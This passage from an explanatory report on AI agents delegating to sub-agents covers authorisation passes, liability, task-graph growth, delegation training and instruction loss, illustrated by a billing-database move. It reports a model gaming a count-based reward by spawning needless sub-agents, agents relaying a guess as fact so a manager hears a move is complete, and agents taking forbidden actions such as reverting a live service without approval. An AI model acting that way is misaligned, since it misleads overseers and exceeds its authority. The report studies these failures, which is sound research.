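3. To use a tool, the sub-agent presents the whole chain of passes and proves that it holds the matching secret key.
4. Software in front of the tool checks every signature and confirms that each pass stays within its parent's tools, values, lifetime and depth. If any step fails, it rejects the request.

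In Niyikiza's example, the root pass lets an agent read two quarterly reports and search an index for an hour. The derived pass lets another agent read one of the reports for half an hour but not search the index.

Niyikiza acknowledges that the passes don't control which of the permitted actions an agent takes, in what order or how often. The copying agent could write the same wrong amount into every invoice without exceeding its authority. *Bounded Agents* (2026) makes the related criticism that existing authorisation systems don't take into account what an agent has already done. In the billing move, deleting the old database is reasonable after the final check succeeds but disastrous before then, and a fixed list of permissions allows the deletion either at both times or at neither.

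Cancelling a pass is also difficult. The software in Niyikiza's design checks passes offline, so it may keep accepting one that has been cancelled. Niyikiza leaves cancellation to other systems and recommends short lifetimes. *AgentCap* (2026) instead checks at each use whether any pass in the chain has been cancelled. A short lifetime may be enough for reading an old report, but the firm would probably want the check at each use for the switch-over, because half an hour is a long time for an agent to keep changing a live database.

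None of this is an established standard yet. Niyikiza's document is an individual draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it expires on 17 December 2026. A competing draft, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), would limit authority at each step in magnitude as well as in scope and time. OAuth, the most common framework for letting programs act for users, can record who delegated to whom, but recording this doesn't narrow the authority being delegated. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every service along a chain trace an agent's authority back to a person.

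The US standards agency NIST is also at an early stage. Its draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), came out in February and drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Several proposals call for authority to narrow at each step, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

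### The weakest agent in the chain

An agent may have the right permissions and still be too unreliable to use them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) proposes giving each agent a tier based on three tests. The tests measure how well the agent follows constraints, whether it resists made-up facts, and whether it changes its position in an ethical dilemma when it has reason to. The lowest of the three results determines the tier, so an agent that ignores constraints can't compensate by being good at spotting falsehoods.

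The same rule applies to a chain of agents A₁ to Aₘ:

tier(chain) = min(tier(A₁), …, tier(Aₘ))

Suppose the switch-over requires tier 3. An orchestrator at tier 4 delegates it to an agent at tier 3, which passes part of it to a cheaper agent at tier 2. The chain takes the lowest tier among its agents, so it is now at tier 2 and isn't allowed to carry out the switch-over. Without this rule, a highly rated agent could win a contract and hand it to one that wouldn't have qualified. Baxi also proves that agents with different weaknesses can't reach a higher tier by working together.

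The rule would matter most when an orchestrator delegates to cheaper models or agents from other firms. If all the sub-agents run on the same model with similar instructions, they will probably have the same tier. Baxi's proofs take the tests as given, so they don't establish that an agent with high scores can be trusted with invoices. The design covers only tasks whose constraints and results a machine can check, which excludes the layout of the monthly reports.

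### Who answers for a sub-agent's mistake

Baxi's rules also make the delegating agent liable if its sub-agent violates the constraints of the task. Tomašev and colleagues explain how this works when agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the task to C. A has a contract with B but none with C. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their contract. B can't avoid this by blaming C, but it can seek compensation from C under the contract between B and C.

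This arrangement makes sense because B chose C, wrote its contract and accepted its result, while A may not know that C exists. If delegating a task removed responsibility for it, B could accept any job, pass it to the cheapest agent available and lose nothing when the work failed.

Checking follows the same path. A checks B's own work, then uses a signed statement that B submits with the result to check that B verified C's work. In the billing move, if a mistake in the payments part causes refunds to go missing, the orchestrator can reject the whole program under its contract with the agent that adapted it.

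Liability means little, though, if the liable party has nothing to lose. Ye and Tan point out that sanctions don't work on agents that exist for only one task, so their system halts an agent that breaks its limits. For markets in which agents work for different owners, Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent deposit money before starting and forfeit it if the work fails. A firm that runs all the agents itself bears the loss, because there is nobody else to compensate it.

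In a long chain, the person at the top can't reasonably audit an agent several levels below. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", predefined points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions. In the billing move, the obvious place for a firebreak is just before an agent deletes the old database.

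### When sub-contracting costs nothing extra

Economists have studied a similar chain, in which a buyer hires a contractor and the contractor hires a subcontractor. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995), in *Hierarchical Decentralization of Incentive Contracts*, asked when the buyer does as well this way as by contracting with both directly. In the standard model, each supplier knows its own costs but the buyer doesn't, and Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, describes two ways the buyer can lose out.

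The contractor may keep too much of the work, because it earns more on what it produces itself. It can also add its own markup on top of the subcontractor's. If a subcontractor with costs of $100 charges $120, and the contractor adds another 20%, the buyer pays $144. The buyer can't easily object, because it doesn't know what the subcontractor charged.

Both losses disappear under three conditions:

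1. **Observation:** the buyer can see either how much the contractor produces itself or what it pays the subcontractor.
2. **Order:** the buyer and the contractor agree their contract before the contractor negotiates or communicates with the subcontractor.
3. **Risk:** the contractor cares only about its average profit, and nothing limits the losses it can bear.

Observation lets the buyer reward the contractor for outsourcing or penalise it for doing work it should have outsourced. The other two conditions let the buyer charge the contractor in advance for the profit it expects to make from knowing the subcontractor's price. This works only if the contractor doesn't know the price yet and can bear the loss if the price turns out to be high. Mookherjee notes that all three conditions are necessary except in special cases. For example, observation is unnecessary when the two suppliers' contributions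 can't replace each other.

Sub-agents inside one firm don't keep any profits, so the markups don't arise in this form, and the firm can log what each agent spends. The conditions are much harder to meet in a market of agents with different owners. Tomašev and colleagues want an agent to collect estimates of cost and success from possible sub-agents before settling on a plan. If it does this before agreeing to its own contract, it learns the prices first, which breaks the condition on order. An agent without assets also can't bear a loss, and a deposit covers losses only up to the amount deposited.

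Even if all three conditions hold, delegation does only as well as direct contracting. The standard model assumes that communication is free and that the buyer can process any amount of information, so it leaves out the main reason to delegate. A manager uses an orchestrator to avoid writing and checking every contract, not to get better prices.

### Why every contract has gaps

The model also assumes that the parties can write down everything that matters. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this is routinely impossible. In its example, a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties presumably didn't mean that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

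Several of the reasons that economics and law give for gaps in contracts apply to the copying contract. The orchestrator may not think of every case, such as a customer who changes an invoice during the copying, or it may decide that covering a case isn't worth the effort. Some terms are impractical to verify, such as a requirement that the agent read every error message carefully. Parties may also leave an issue out on purpose because raising it would reveal information they want to keep private.

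Drafting takes much less effort with a language model, so an orchestrator could write a 50-page contract for every sub-agent. The contract could then include cases the orchestrator foresaw but would otherwise have left out to save effort. It wouldn't help with cases nobody foresaw or terms nobody can verify, and someone would have to read the 50 pages.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. For example, a court wouldn't make the buyer pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Suppose the copying agent finds a column of customers' passwords that the firm should never have stored in readable form. Its contract requires it to copy every record. A careful engineer would stop and ask, and a current language model might too, having learnt from much human writing about security.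 But the contract doesn't require the agent to stop, and copying the passwords would meet every success condition.

Sometimes it makes sense to leave a gap in a contract until more information is available. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this planned renegotiation, and Tomašev and colleagues want contracts between agents to allow it when circumstances change. Ye and Tan's life cycle has no state for renegotiation, since an active contract can only end. The orchestrator can get much the same effect by adding a termination condition that makes the agent stop and report back if it finds data that the inventory doesn't describe. The orchestrator can then draft a new contract or, if it doesn't know what the firm would want, ask the manager. The manager would have to decide what to do about the passwords, but could do so before they reach the new database.

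## How task graphs grow, and when growth improves the result

A manager can answer one question about a column of passwords, but the number of such questions depends on how many contracts the agents write, and that number can rise quickly. The billing move has only nine nodes because just one of the five sub-agents split its task. If all five had split their tasks into five, and the new sub-agents had done the same, the graph would have 156 nodes.

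### The size of a full tree

Let b be the branching factor and d the depth. A full tree has one node at the top, b nodes at depth one, b² at depth two, and so on, so the total N is:

N = 1 + b + b² + … + b^d

Multiplying both sides by b shifts every term up by one power. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except the last term and the first:

bN − N = b^(d+1) − 1

N = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

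The formula holds for any b above 1. With b = 5 it gives:

| Depth | Tasks | Leaves | Possible dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 31 | 25 | 465 |
| 3 | 156 | 125 | 12,090 |
| 4 | 781 | 625 | 304,590 |
| 5 | 3,906 | 3,125 | 7,626,465 |

The last column counts pairs of tasks, which for n tasks is n(n − 1)/2. This is also the maximum number of dependencies, because a task graph has no cycles and so two tasks can have at most one arrow between them. A real graph has far fewer dependencies, but closely related tasks can have a large share of the possible ones. For example, the five billing sub-contracts have seven of the ten possible dependencies.

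Adding a level to a task graph can add more tasks than adding a branch at every split. In a graph with five branches at every split and three levels below the root, there are 156 tasks. A sixth branch at every split raises the total to 259, while a fourth level raises it to 781.

Real trees are uneven, so their average size is also useful to know. Suppose every task has the same probability p of splitting into five, independently of the others, and nothing limits the depth. Each task then has 5p children on average, and each child starts a tree with the same expected size E as the whole. So E = 1 + 5p × E, which gives E = 1/(1 − 5p) when p is below 20%. The average tree has 2 tasks at 10%, 10 at 18%, and 20 at 19%. At 20% the average becomes infinite, and above that some trees never stop growing. Near 20%, a small increase in how readily agents delegate can therefore make the graph much larger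 or let it grow without limit.

### Growth during the work

The formula applies when every sub-contract succeeds on the first attempt. If each can be retried once, and a retry repeats all the splitting below it, an agent with five tasks to hand out can start ten sub-agents. In the worst case, a tree of depth three then has 1,111 nodes instead of 156.

Repairs and new plans also add tasks. If invoices were missing in the billing move, the repair would add at least four tasks: finding the cause, fixing it, copying the records again and repeating the final check. If the orchestrator changes the schema halfway through, it needs new contracts for copying and adapting, and the finished tasks stay in the graph, though nobody will use their results.

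A graph can also grow without improving the result, because an agent can pass its entire task to a sub-agent, which can do the same. Each step adds only a contract and a report. Anthropic's (2026) change log for Claude Code lists a change on 7 July 2026 that makes sub-agents less likely to do this. Ten days later, Anthropic capped the number of sub-agents in a session at 200 to stop "runaway delegation loops".

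### Why no general test can replace a limit

Erol, Hendler and Nau proved that no algorithm can determine beforehand, for every hierarchical planning problem, whether the splitting will end in a plan.

The difficulty arises when a task can expand into itself. For example, a method for copying a table might first copy every table that table refers to. If the invoices table refers to customers, and each customer's record refers to their latest invoice, then copying either table requires first copying the other. A program can easily detect this loop, but it shouldn't reject every method that uses itself, because many are sound. A method that halves a list and applies itself to each half stops once the lists are short enough.

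The proof translates a problem already known to be unsolvable into a planning problem. A context-free grammar is a set of rules that build strings of letters by replacing one symbol at a time. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of such grammars, whether both can produce the same string. Erol and colleagues turned each symbol into a compound task and each rule into a method. They then added conditions that force letters from the two grammars to alternate, with each letter from one matching the next letter from the other. A plan exists exactly when both grammars can produce the same string, so an algorithm that could always decide whether a plan exists could also decide this for every pair of grammars, which is impossible.

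This is compatible with the proof that UMCP is sound and complete. An exhaustive search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever if none does. An observer therefore can't tell whether a search that is still running will ever find a plan.

Restrictions on the methods make the question decidable again:

- **No recursion:** a task may never reappear among its own descendants, so every expansion has a finite depth.
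- **Fixed order:** the sub-tasks in every method must follow one another in a set sequence, so two expansions can't interleave as they do in the proof.
- **One compound task:** each method contains at most one task that needs further splitting, and it comes last.

Each restriction excludes useful plans. A fixed order, for example, would prevent agents from copying the data and adapting the program at the same time.

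An agent that splits goals in English has no fixed list of methods, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly. But the agent can take on any problem that a formal planner can, so a reliable test is no more likely to exist for it. The practical alternative is to cap both the depth and the branching factor, which keeps the number of tasks finite, or to set a fixed budget, which also forces the process to stop. A depth cap will sometimes block a plan that needs one more level. The agent then has to do the work itself or report failure, which is a much smaller problem than a loop that runs undetected for eleven days.

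### Limits in current systems

Anthropic (2026) introduced the limit of five levels in Claude Code "to prevent runaway concurrent trees", then changed its limits several times over the following weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Limits in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 8–12 June | Five levels of sub-agents |
| 17 July | At most 200 sub-agents started per session, unless the user changes the number |
| 21 July | At most 20 running at once, and only one level by default |
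| 24 July | Three levels by default; scripted workflows should aim for fewer than 15 agents |
| Late November | Three levels and 20 running at once by default; no limit on the total |

With five branches at each split, three levels allow 155 sub-agents and five levels allow 3,905. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a sub-agent at the lowest permitted level doesn't receive the tool for starting others, so it does all its work itself and returns one summary.

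The cap of 20 concurrent sub-agents limits how fast the graph grows but not its final size, because new sub-agents can start as others finish. Claude can also resume a finished sub-agent when 20 are running, and the cap doesn't apply in a mode called ultracode. The figure of 15 agents per workflow is only advice to the model.

Limiting depth does little to limit the size of a task graph if each agent can start any number of others. Lumer and colleagues limit depth to three by default but don't limit the number of sub-agents. In their example, a document with 1,772 entries gets one sub-agent per entry. If each of those sub-agents started as many again, the tree would have more than 3 million nodes at depth two. OpenClaw, another agent program, therefore also limits branching. By default, an agent can have five active children at a time, though it can replace them as they finish.

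The best-known wide graph is the agent swarm in Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites Moonshot's figures of up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 steps for version K2.5, and up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps for K2.6. In K2.5, all sub-agents worked directly under one orchestrator, so the largest graph had 101 nodes and a depth of one. At that size, each sub-agent had about 15 steps, enough for a short search but not for adapting a billing program.

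### Training an agent to delegate

A limit prevents the worst growth, but it doesn't help an agent decide which splits are worthwhile. Most systems leave that decision to a model that wasn't trained specifically for delegation. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to delegate through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that received a high numerical reward. Every agent in the tree was a copy of the same model, so the model learnt both to write sub-tasks and to carry them out.

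For an agent with task X and a set of children C(X), the reward is:

R(X) = s(X) + λ · (1 / |C(X)|) · Σ s(c), summed over all children c in C(X)

Here s is a score between 0 and 1 for how well an agent completed its own task. The second term is a bonus for delegating well, equal to the average score of the agent's sub-agents multiplied by a constant λ, or zero if it has no sub-agents. Suppose λ is 0.4 and the agent that adapts the billing program has three sub-agents. If the payments part fails and makes the whole program fail, the agent still earns 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, for the two parts that worked. If everything succeeds, it earns 1.4.

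To judge whether a reward is good or bad, the method runs the same goal several times and compares each agent's reward with the top-level agents' average in the other runs. It also gives every level of the tree the same total weight. Otherwise, the 125 leaves in a tree of 156 agents would dominate training, and the model would learn little about splitting the original goal.

In a test on crafting tasks, success was 61% when every agent received the top-level agent's reward and all agents counted equally. Weighting agents by level alone raised it to 79%, and giving each agent its own reward alone raised it to 75%. Doing both raised it to 89%.

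Gandhi and colleagues compared the recursive agents with single agents on three benchmarks, training small open models for each:

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Recursive agent | Time taken by the recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth (hard tasks) | Craft an item through seven to nine levels of ingredients | 20% | 88% | 2.5 times faster |
| Oolong-Real | Answer questions about very long transcripts of games | 0.203 (average score) | 0.320 (average score) | 14 times slower |
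| DeepDive | Answer questions that need a chain of web searches | 24% | 40% | 18 times slower |

The times cover only tasks on which both kinds of agent had some success. They differ so much because subtasks depend on each other more in some tasks than in others. In the crafting game, 84% of the delegations ran in parallel, but in DeepDive, where each search depends on the last, under 2% did. The single agent was fast on the transcripts partly because it had learnt to search them for text patterns instead of reading them.

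In the crafting experiment, the model trained only on tasks with four to six levels of ingredients, with delegation capped at six levels. The cap was twelve in the evaluation, and agents delegated up to ten levels deep on harder tasks. The single agent's context window was large enough for every task, so a lack of memory doesn't explain its 20% success rate. With a window of only 8,000 tokens, the single agent solved none of the hard tasks, while the recursive agent still solved 88%.

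Elsewhere, depth also depended on what the task required. On the transcripts, nearly all successful runs used one level of sub-agents, each reading part of the text. In DeepDive, the maximum depth averaged 2.9 for questions that both agents answered and 4, the depth limit, for questions that only the recursive agent answered.

However, the recursive agents used more computation. On hard crafting tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 694 steps and the single agent took 252. Gandhi and colleagues don't compare the two using equal amounts of computation. Crafting also suits recursion unusually well, because making each ingredient is a smaller version of the original task and software can check exactly whether the agent made it. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that real work often splits into different kinds of tasks, such as searching, programming and debugging.

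### Paying for the number of sub-tasks

One of their experiments shows how a poorly chosen reward makes a graph grow. In place of the average score of the children, Gandhi and colleagues rewarded the number of children that succeeded:

R(X) = s(X) + λ · Σ s(c)

With λ at 0.4, an agent that starts 20 trivial sub-tasks earns a bonus of 8, compared with 1 for completing its own task. The model learnt to exploit this by launching more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks. Each training step took longer, and the success rate collapsed after about 40 steps. When the bonus used the average instead of the number, training remained stable.

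The average doesn't fully fix the problem, since an agent can still earn the full bonus by delegating one easy task. In the crafting game and DeepDive, the model already delegated enough at the start of training, so Gandhi and colleagues set λ to zero there. A firm could create the same incentive without training a model, for example by judging its orchestrators on how many sub-contracts they complete. An orchestrator could then score well even if the billing service was still on the old database.

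### What sub-agents add to a strong coding agent

The models in these experiments were small, and a stronger agent may need less help. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested this in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* on much larger jobs, building whole programs or libraries from scratch. They ran Codex with and without permission to use sub-agents and scored the results with tests that the agents couldn't see. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks, NL2Repo and ProgramBench. NL2Repo provides a written specification. ProgramBench also provides a working copy of the program, which the agent can run but whose code it can't read.

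| Benchmark and model | Single agent | With sub-agents | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times |

The gains are small compared with the random variation. With GPT-5.6 Sol, two runs of the same set-up on the same ProgramBench task differed by about 7 points on average. The largest gain was 4.7 points, and more than half of it came from one task on which the single agent had failed badly. At equal cost, the single agent did as well as the groups or better. After spending $3 on ProgramBench, single GPT-5.6 agents averaged 67.6%, while the groups had not yet passed any tests. Groups that used a cheaper model for the sub-agents scored below the single agent and still cost more.

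Sub-agents saved time only when the tests could score their work separately. On NL2Repo, where the tests check each module on its own, the groups had reached 47% after five minutes, compared with 17% for single agents. On ProgramBench, the tests run the whole program, so nothing passes until an agent has connected the modules. The main agent in a group wrote the connecting file later than a single agent did, and the groups lost their early lead.

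To find out why sub-agents helped more on the hard ProgramBench tasks, Lyu and colleagues read 17 runs of a single GPT-5.6 agent working on such tasks. In every run, the agent stopped right after a check passed, often while many hidden tests still failed. The groups of agents ran more comparisons with the original program. So Lyu and colleagues added one sentence to the single agent's instructions, telling it to try out the original program thoroughly before writing its own and to check each recorded behaviour at the end.

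| Model, on 16 hard tasks | Single agent | Gain from sub-agents | Gain from the added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, adding the sentence achieved about three-quarters of the average gain from sub-agents. It raised the cost by 50%, while sub-agents raised it by 275%. The median gain was only 1.3 points from the sentence and 4.9 from sub-agents, so a few tasks account for much of the average gain. The newest model worked for longer before stopping, and neither the sentence nor sub-agents improved its results much.

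Sub-agents were more likely to help in very long runs. Lyu and colleagues had a single agent and a group of agents each work for hours on three hard tasks. On one, a program for viewing differences between files, the single GPT-5.6 agent put all 7,728 lines of its code in one file. The group divided its code among 22 files and ended clearly ahead, even at equal cost. On another task the group ended behind, partly because its main agent added an error check that rejected valid programs. It then ran 27 checks, all on one-line programs that couldn't reveal the mistake.

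Splitting work into modules can leave a shared requirement unassigned, as happened in an extra test with a programming-language interpreter. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine libraries to a sub-agent. Two libraries needed access to the core's record of which functions were running, but no agent had the job of providing it. That gap accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that only the single agent passed.

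Some evidence is more favorable to sub-agents. In a smaller trial with Claude Code and Opus 5.5, groups gained 12.6 to 18.6 points on three ProgramBench tasks, at 2.6 to 5.2 times the cost. On the six tasks where the main agent chose to start at most two sub-agents, the scores were within 2 points of each other, so the model seems to have delegated most where delegation helped. Researchers also disagree about which tasks benefit. In a study cited by Lyu and colleagues, Samway and colleagues ran a purpose-built team of agents on all 200 ProgramBench tasks and found the largest gains on the easy ones.

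### When a smaller graph does as well

The crafting and programming results are compatible because the tasks differ in ways that affect delegation. Ingredients are separate, similar to one another and easy to check, whereas program modules share assumptions, and a mistake in one may only appear when they run together. The single agents also differed, since a small model lost track of a long crafting task while GPT-6.1 Sol could work alone for an hour and still check its results. The programming study also provides little evidence about deep graphs, because Codex limits delegation to one level by default.

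Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises many firms to use fewer sub-agents. In comparisons across several large companies, a single agent that loaded specialised instructions when it needed them frequently produced better work than a group of specialists, often faster and at lower cost. One company used about a dozen specialist sub-agents for customer service and struggled to keep their tone consistent. Anthropic often finds that each team in a company has built its own sub-agent, so the task graph reflects the organisation chart rather than the structure of the work.

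Anthropic would keep sub-agents when too much material in the context measurably harms the agent's work, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent confuses its tools or receives conflicting instructions. It also considers them useful for verification and for separating permissions. Narrower permissions can justify a separate agent for copying invoices, even if it copies them no better than the orchestrator.

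By these criteria, the billing move needs fewer agents than it first seemed to. An ordinary script can copy all 200 tables and compare their checksums without a language model reading any records, so the copying doesn't need a sub-agent for each table. Sub-agents become useful if many tables need separate judgement, such as matching old customer names to new accounts. Invoices, payments and reports probably share code for handling amounts and dates, so one agent could adapt all three in turn. It can record and test each part separately, as agents using Spine do. The final check still benefits from a fresh agent.

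The firm should therefore start with the single agent, give it clear instructions to check its work, and add sub-agents only where a comparison at equal cost shows a benefit. It would need to repeat that comparison when it changes models, because the average gain from sub-agents on the hard programming tasks fell from 8.8 points to 2.8 over three generations of the same model family.

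## What is lost as instructions pass down and results pass up

Each extra level of agents adds a contract on the way down and a report on the way up. The manager's requirement to lose no invoices can change at any of these steps, even if each agent responds sensibly to the message it receives.

### One requirement on its way down and back

Suppose the firm's oldest invoices come in several outdated formats. The copying agent delegates them to a second agent, which delegates the invoices from 2009 to a third.

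| From | To | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Orchestrator | Move the billing service without losing any invoices. |
| Orchestrator | Copying agent | Copy every record in the inventory. If a record won't convert, stop and ask the manager. |
| Copying agent | Second agent | Copy the invoices from before 2015. Some may not convert, so check with the manager if necessary. |
| Second agent | Third agent | Copy the invoices from 2009 and skip any that don't convert. |

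The orchestrator replaces "invoices" with "records in the inventory", which excludes invoices that exist only as scanned files. The copying agent turns the order to stop into a suggestion, and the second agent drops it. The third agent has no information that the manager cares about every invoice, so skipping a few seems reasonable.

It copies 4,188 invoices, skips 12 with unreadable dates and reports that these may be drafts. The second agent reports 12 skipped drafts. The copying agent reports that it has copied all the old invoices except a few invalid drafts, and the orchestrator tells the manager that the move is complete. The agents have reported a guess as fact and then left it out, although none of them meant to deceive anyone. Comparing record counts would reveal the 12 skipped invoices but not the missing scanned ones, because the inventory never included those.

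### How a "must" turns into a "maybe"

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, measured the kind of change that happened to the order to stop. In each test, a model reviewed a business request blocked by an unmet condition, such as an unapproved security review. It correctly identified the condition in all 1,296 runs. A separate agent then received a handoff note and had to choose an action without seeing the original rules.

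| Handoff | Obstacle weakened or lost | Agent chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle stated directly and in full | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that keeps a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Summary after several simulated handoffs | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |

The notes often still mentioned the obstacle but made it sound less serious. In one example, the note described the missing approval as a formality, and the next agent sent the document. A search for the word "approval" would not have revealed the problem.

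Sun and colleagues deliberately weakened the descriptions of obstacles in the handoffs and used invented business tasks, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary work. Their tests of repaired notes are more informative. A full description of an obstacle had four parts: an order to stop, the unmet condition, who could resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. Adding all four to damaged notes reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. In a similar comparison, adding only the order to stop reduced the rate from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the unmet condition left it at 73.4%. The copying agent should therefore pass on the order to stop unchanged, even if it shortens everything else.

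Telling the last agent to check its authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, to 1.6%. But the note was still damaged, so any other agent that received it would have started from the same faulty text.

The same thing can happen when software condenses the history of a single agent. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes an agent that had to restore a failed online service. When the condensed history included a ban on reverting to an older version without approval, the agent asked the person in charge. When the history left out the ban, the same model reverted the live service without asking.

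Prohibitions may be especially likely to be lost. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) gave models eight rules for a debugging job. As the work went on, the models broke more of the prohibitions, but they almost always followed a rule to begin each answer with a status line. "Lose no invoice" is also a prohibition, so an orchestrator could add a required action, such as reporting the number of invoices in each database and listing every difference.

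It also has to give that job to an agent that can do it. The third agent can't tell whether an invoice is missing if it has never seen the inventory. *SARC* (2026) proposes that software evaluate each rule at the deepest level where the necessary information is available. For the invoice count, that is probably the level of the copying agent, which received the inventory with its contract.

### The zone of indifference

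The third agent could have asked whether the manager would accept skipped invoices. People in organisations often don't ask such questions either. Once they accept someone's authority, they have a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without questioning them.

Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea of a zone of indifference to AI agents. Safety training and standing instructions set this zone for current models, which comply with a request unless it clearly breaks a rule. "Skip any that don't convert" breaks no rule, so a model would comply. When A delegates to B and B delegates to C, each agent can act as "an unthinking router" and pass a slight misunderstanding down the chain without examining it.

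Differences in ability can make this worse. In aviation, a large gap in rank or experience, called a steep "authority gradient", discourages a junior from speaking up. Tomašev and colleagues expect similar problems among agents because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them. A capable orchestrator may also overestimate what a cheaper sub-agent can do and give it a task that is too hard.

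They want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous in its context, and then to challenge the agent that sent it or ask a person. They don't test this. If every agent in a tree of 156 sent the manager one question, delegation would save the manager little time, so most questions would have to go to the agent one level up. In the example, the second agent could have answered a question from the third by rereading its own contract, which still mentioned the manager.

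### Williamson's model of control loss

Information is also lost between the levels of a firm, and *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (Williamson, 1967) uses this loss to explain why firms don't grow without limit. It draws on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett in which each person reproduced a text or picture from the previous person's version. In an account quoted in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015), a drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after 18 people had redrawn it. Names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings, yet people often believed they had passed on everything important.

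Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out, and let s be the number of subordinates per manager. At depth d there are s^d workers, and each carries out a fraction α^d of the original intent. Their effective output is:

s^d × α^d = (αs)^d

With α = 0.9, s = 5 and d = 3, this gives 4.5³, or about 91. Without loss, the result would be 5³ = 125, so the firm loses about 27% of the work. Williamson expected some loss even when subordinates fully shared their superiors' goals, because transmission is imperfect and one manager can take in only so much.

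Depth still increases total output as long as αs is above 1. But the cost of the workers grows as s^d, which is faster than (αs)^d. Suppose each worker costs 0.6 units and could produce 1 unit if nothing were lost:

| Depth | Workers | Effective output | Output minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 25 | 20.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 125 | 91.1 | 16.1 |
| 4 | 625 | 410.1 | 35.1 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 1,845.3 | −29.7 |

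Adding a fourth level brings a gain, but adding a fifth turns it into a loss. Williamson's full model also includes managers' wages, which rise with rank, and has a best number of levels whenever α is below 1.

The model assumes that every level loses the same share and that nothing recovers it. Calvo and Wellisz objected in 1978 that the limit disappears if employees can't tell when a superior is checking their work. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this objection and go further than Williamson. In their simulation, a badly informed boss asks worse questions and so gets worse answers, and control collapsed within 100 rounds in eight of ten runs. This is weak evidence because an earlier version produced no collapse. They considered that unrealistic and made poor questions harm the answers more than proportionally.

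How much of an instruction survives also depends on what the manager tries to control. In data from 215 departments, *The Transmission of Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* found that control over results passed through three levels with little loss, while control over behaviour showed almost no consistency between levels. If agents behave similarly, the instruction "every checksum matches" should survive better than "copy the records carefully". *Control loss and Fayol's gangplanks* adds that links between people at the same level can limit the loss. For example, the copying agent might ask the agent that listed the data whether it had looked for scanned files.

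### How much language models lose at each step

*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) adapts Bartlett's experiment to language models. Each brief contained twelve facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and passed through six agents. Each agent saw only the previous message and had to restate it in full.

A strong model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, preserved at least 97.3% of the facts in each of five formats, and all of them when Zeng told it in plain language to convey every fact and keep names and numbers unchanged. A small model (1.5 billion parameters) preserved 61% to 82%, depending on the format. If each step had lost the same share, α would be at least 0.995 for the strong model and between 0.92 and 0.97 for the small one. These values are based only on surviving facts, whereas Williamson's α measures how much of the intent a subordinate carries out.

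Repeating a message is therefore no longer the main difficulty for a capable model. But an agent that delegates has to select, interpret and rewrite, as the copying agent did with the manager's requirement. Zeng cites a study by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi in which accuracy fell from 90.7% to 22.5% over five stages of delegation. Zeng attributes such drops to pipelines that transform the content at each stage.

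Faithful repetition also preserves mistakes. Zeng replaced one correct name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the small model. The wrong name was still there after the remaining three steps in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, though it had no detectable effect on the accuracy of the other facts.

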